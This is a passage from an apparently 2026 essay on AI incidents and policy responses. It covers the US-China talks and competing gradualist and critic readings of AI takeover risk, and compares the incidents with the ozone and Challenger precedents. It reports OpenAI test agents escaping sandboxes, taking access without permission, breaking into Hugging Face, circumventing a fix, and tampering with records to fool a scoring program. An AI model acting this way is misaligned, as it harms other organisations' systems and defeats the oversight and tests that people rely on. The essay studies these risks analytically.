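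The United States and China have also started to respond. Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced plans for a channel to discuss AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, which Beijing might reasonably take for an attack by the US government. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu said the channel's value would depend on how "incident" was defined and who would answer at each end.

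The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua used broader language about keeping AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described goes beyond the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but people could dispute which actions count as "major".

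Rivalry continued during these talks. In the week of the meeting, the US government tightened its controls on Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The new Congress could pass stronger laws from January, but Trump could veto them.

### Two readings of 2026

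To a gradualist, 2026 looks much like the process Brooks described. Agents caused trouble while they were still clumsy. They interfered with one another's work, left their plans where investigators could read them, and spent days on an attack that gained them nothing. The harm was limited, Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI could still deactivate the model responsible. Within five months, companies had paused training, cancelled a release and accepted outside auditors, and two rival governments had begun to discuss AI incidents.

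A critic would point out that the agents did not need legal authority, robots, or a public that depended on them. One company let them run code and install packages during a test, and they gained the rest of their access without permission. This undermines the gradualist's claim that people have to grant AI power, at least for access to computer systems. OpenAI had intended to confine the agents to sandboxes, the kind of outside limit that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the sandboxes failed to contain them.

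Much of the response was also brief or voluntary. Agents got round the July repair in less than a day, and another model reached the internet in September despite OpenAI's new protections. Companies chose when to pause and resume, and they might have paused more briefly or not at all if their competitors had been further ahead.

Some of the response also gives AI more authority. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It has a good reason, since 1,200 agents can act faster than a human team can read their messages. But a company that relies on AI to watch its AI has to trust the monitors, and would find it hard to switch them off if they were also faulty. Waymo's updates to its taxis similarly fixed a failure by reducing the human role.

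The gradualist is right that the incidents brought a response before any irreversible harm, though the response so far depends largely on the companies' goodwill, as the critic says. Neither side can cite the incidents as a test of the treacherous turn, because the July agents weren't patient and they tampered with records to fool a scoring program, not to hide from people. A group of agents that wanted to stay hidden from people would probably leave fewer messages behind.

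People were also reacting to an AI that had harmed other companies' computers, which almost everyone regards as bad. An AI that took unauthorised control to prevent deaths would divide people. Some would want to punish the developer, while others would ask why the AI had lacked the authority to act. Jedlička suggests that backlash can be strong even when people want different things.

### Two earlier warnings

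The response to ozone loss is an encouraging precedent, because rival countries acted together on a danger that most people couldn't see. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans that used these gases in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which led to a near-total phase-out of the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

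The gases were much easier to control than AI would be. A fairly small number of companies made them, chemists could develop substitutes that still kept food cold, and governments had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty. AI systems can become more capable every few months and may behave differently when researchers test them. A country that gives up advanced AI has no equivalent substitute, and may fear that its rivals will keep developing it.

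The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is closer to what happened inside OpenAI before July. In 1981, on the shuttle programme's second flight, hot gas damaged a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. The damage recurred on later flights, but the shuttles kept coming back, and managers gradually came to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. OpenAI's staff had also seen signs of trouble. They treated the July outage as a security incident and tightened access, but the leaders in charge did not realise that agents had been working together, and the tests resumed.

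Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The comparison with Challenger is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, whose teams had weeks to connect the signs, while NASA had more than four years. It is also too reassuring about AI, because an AI, unlike the shuttle's rubber seals, could learn to pass an inspection. After Challenger, a presidential commission investigated, engineers redesigned the boosters, and the shuttle flew again in 1988. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to investigate the failure and correct it.
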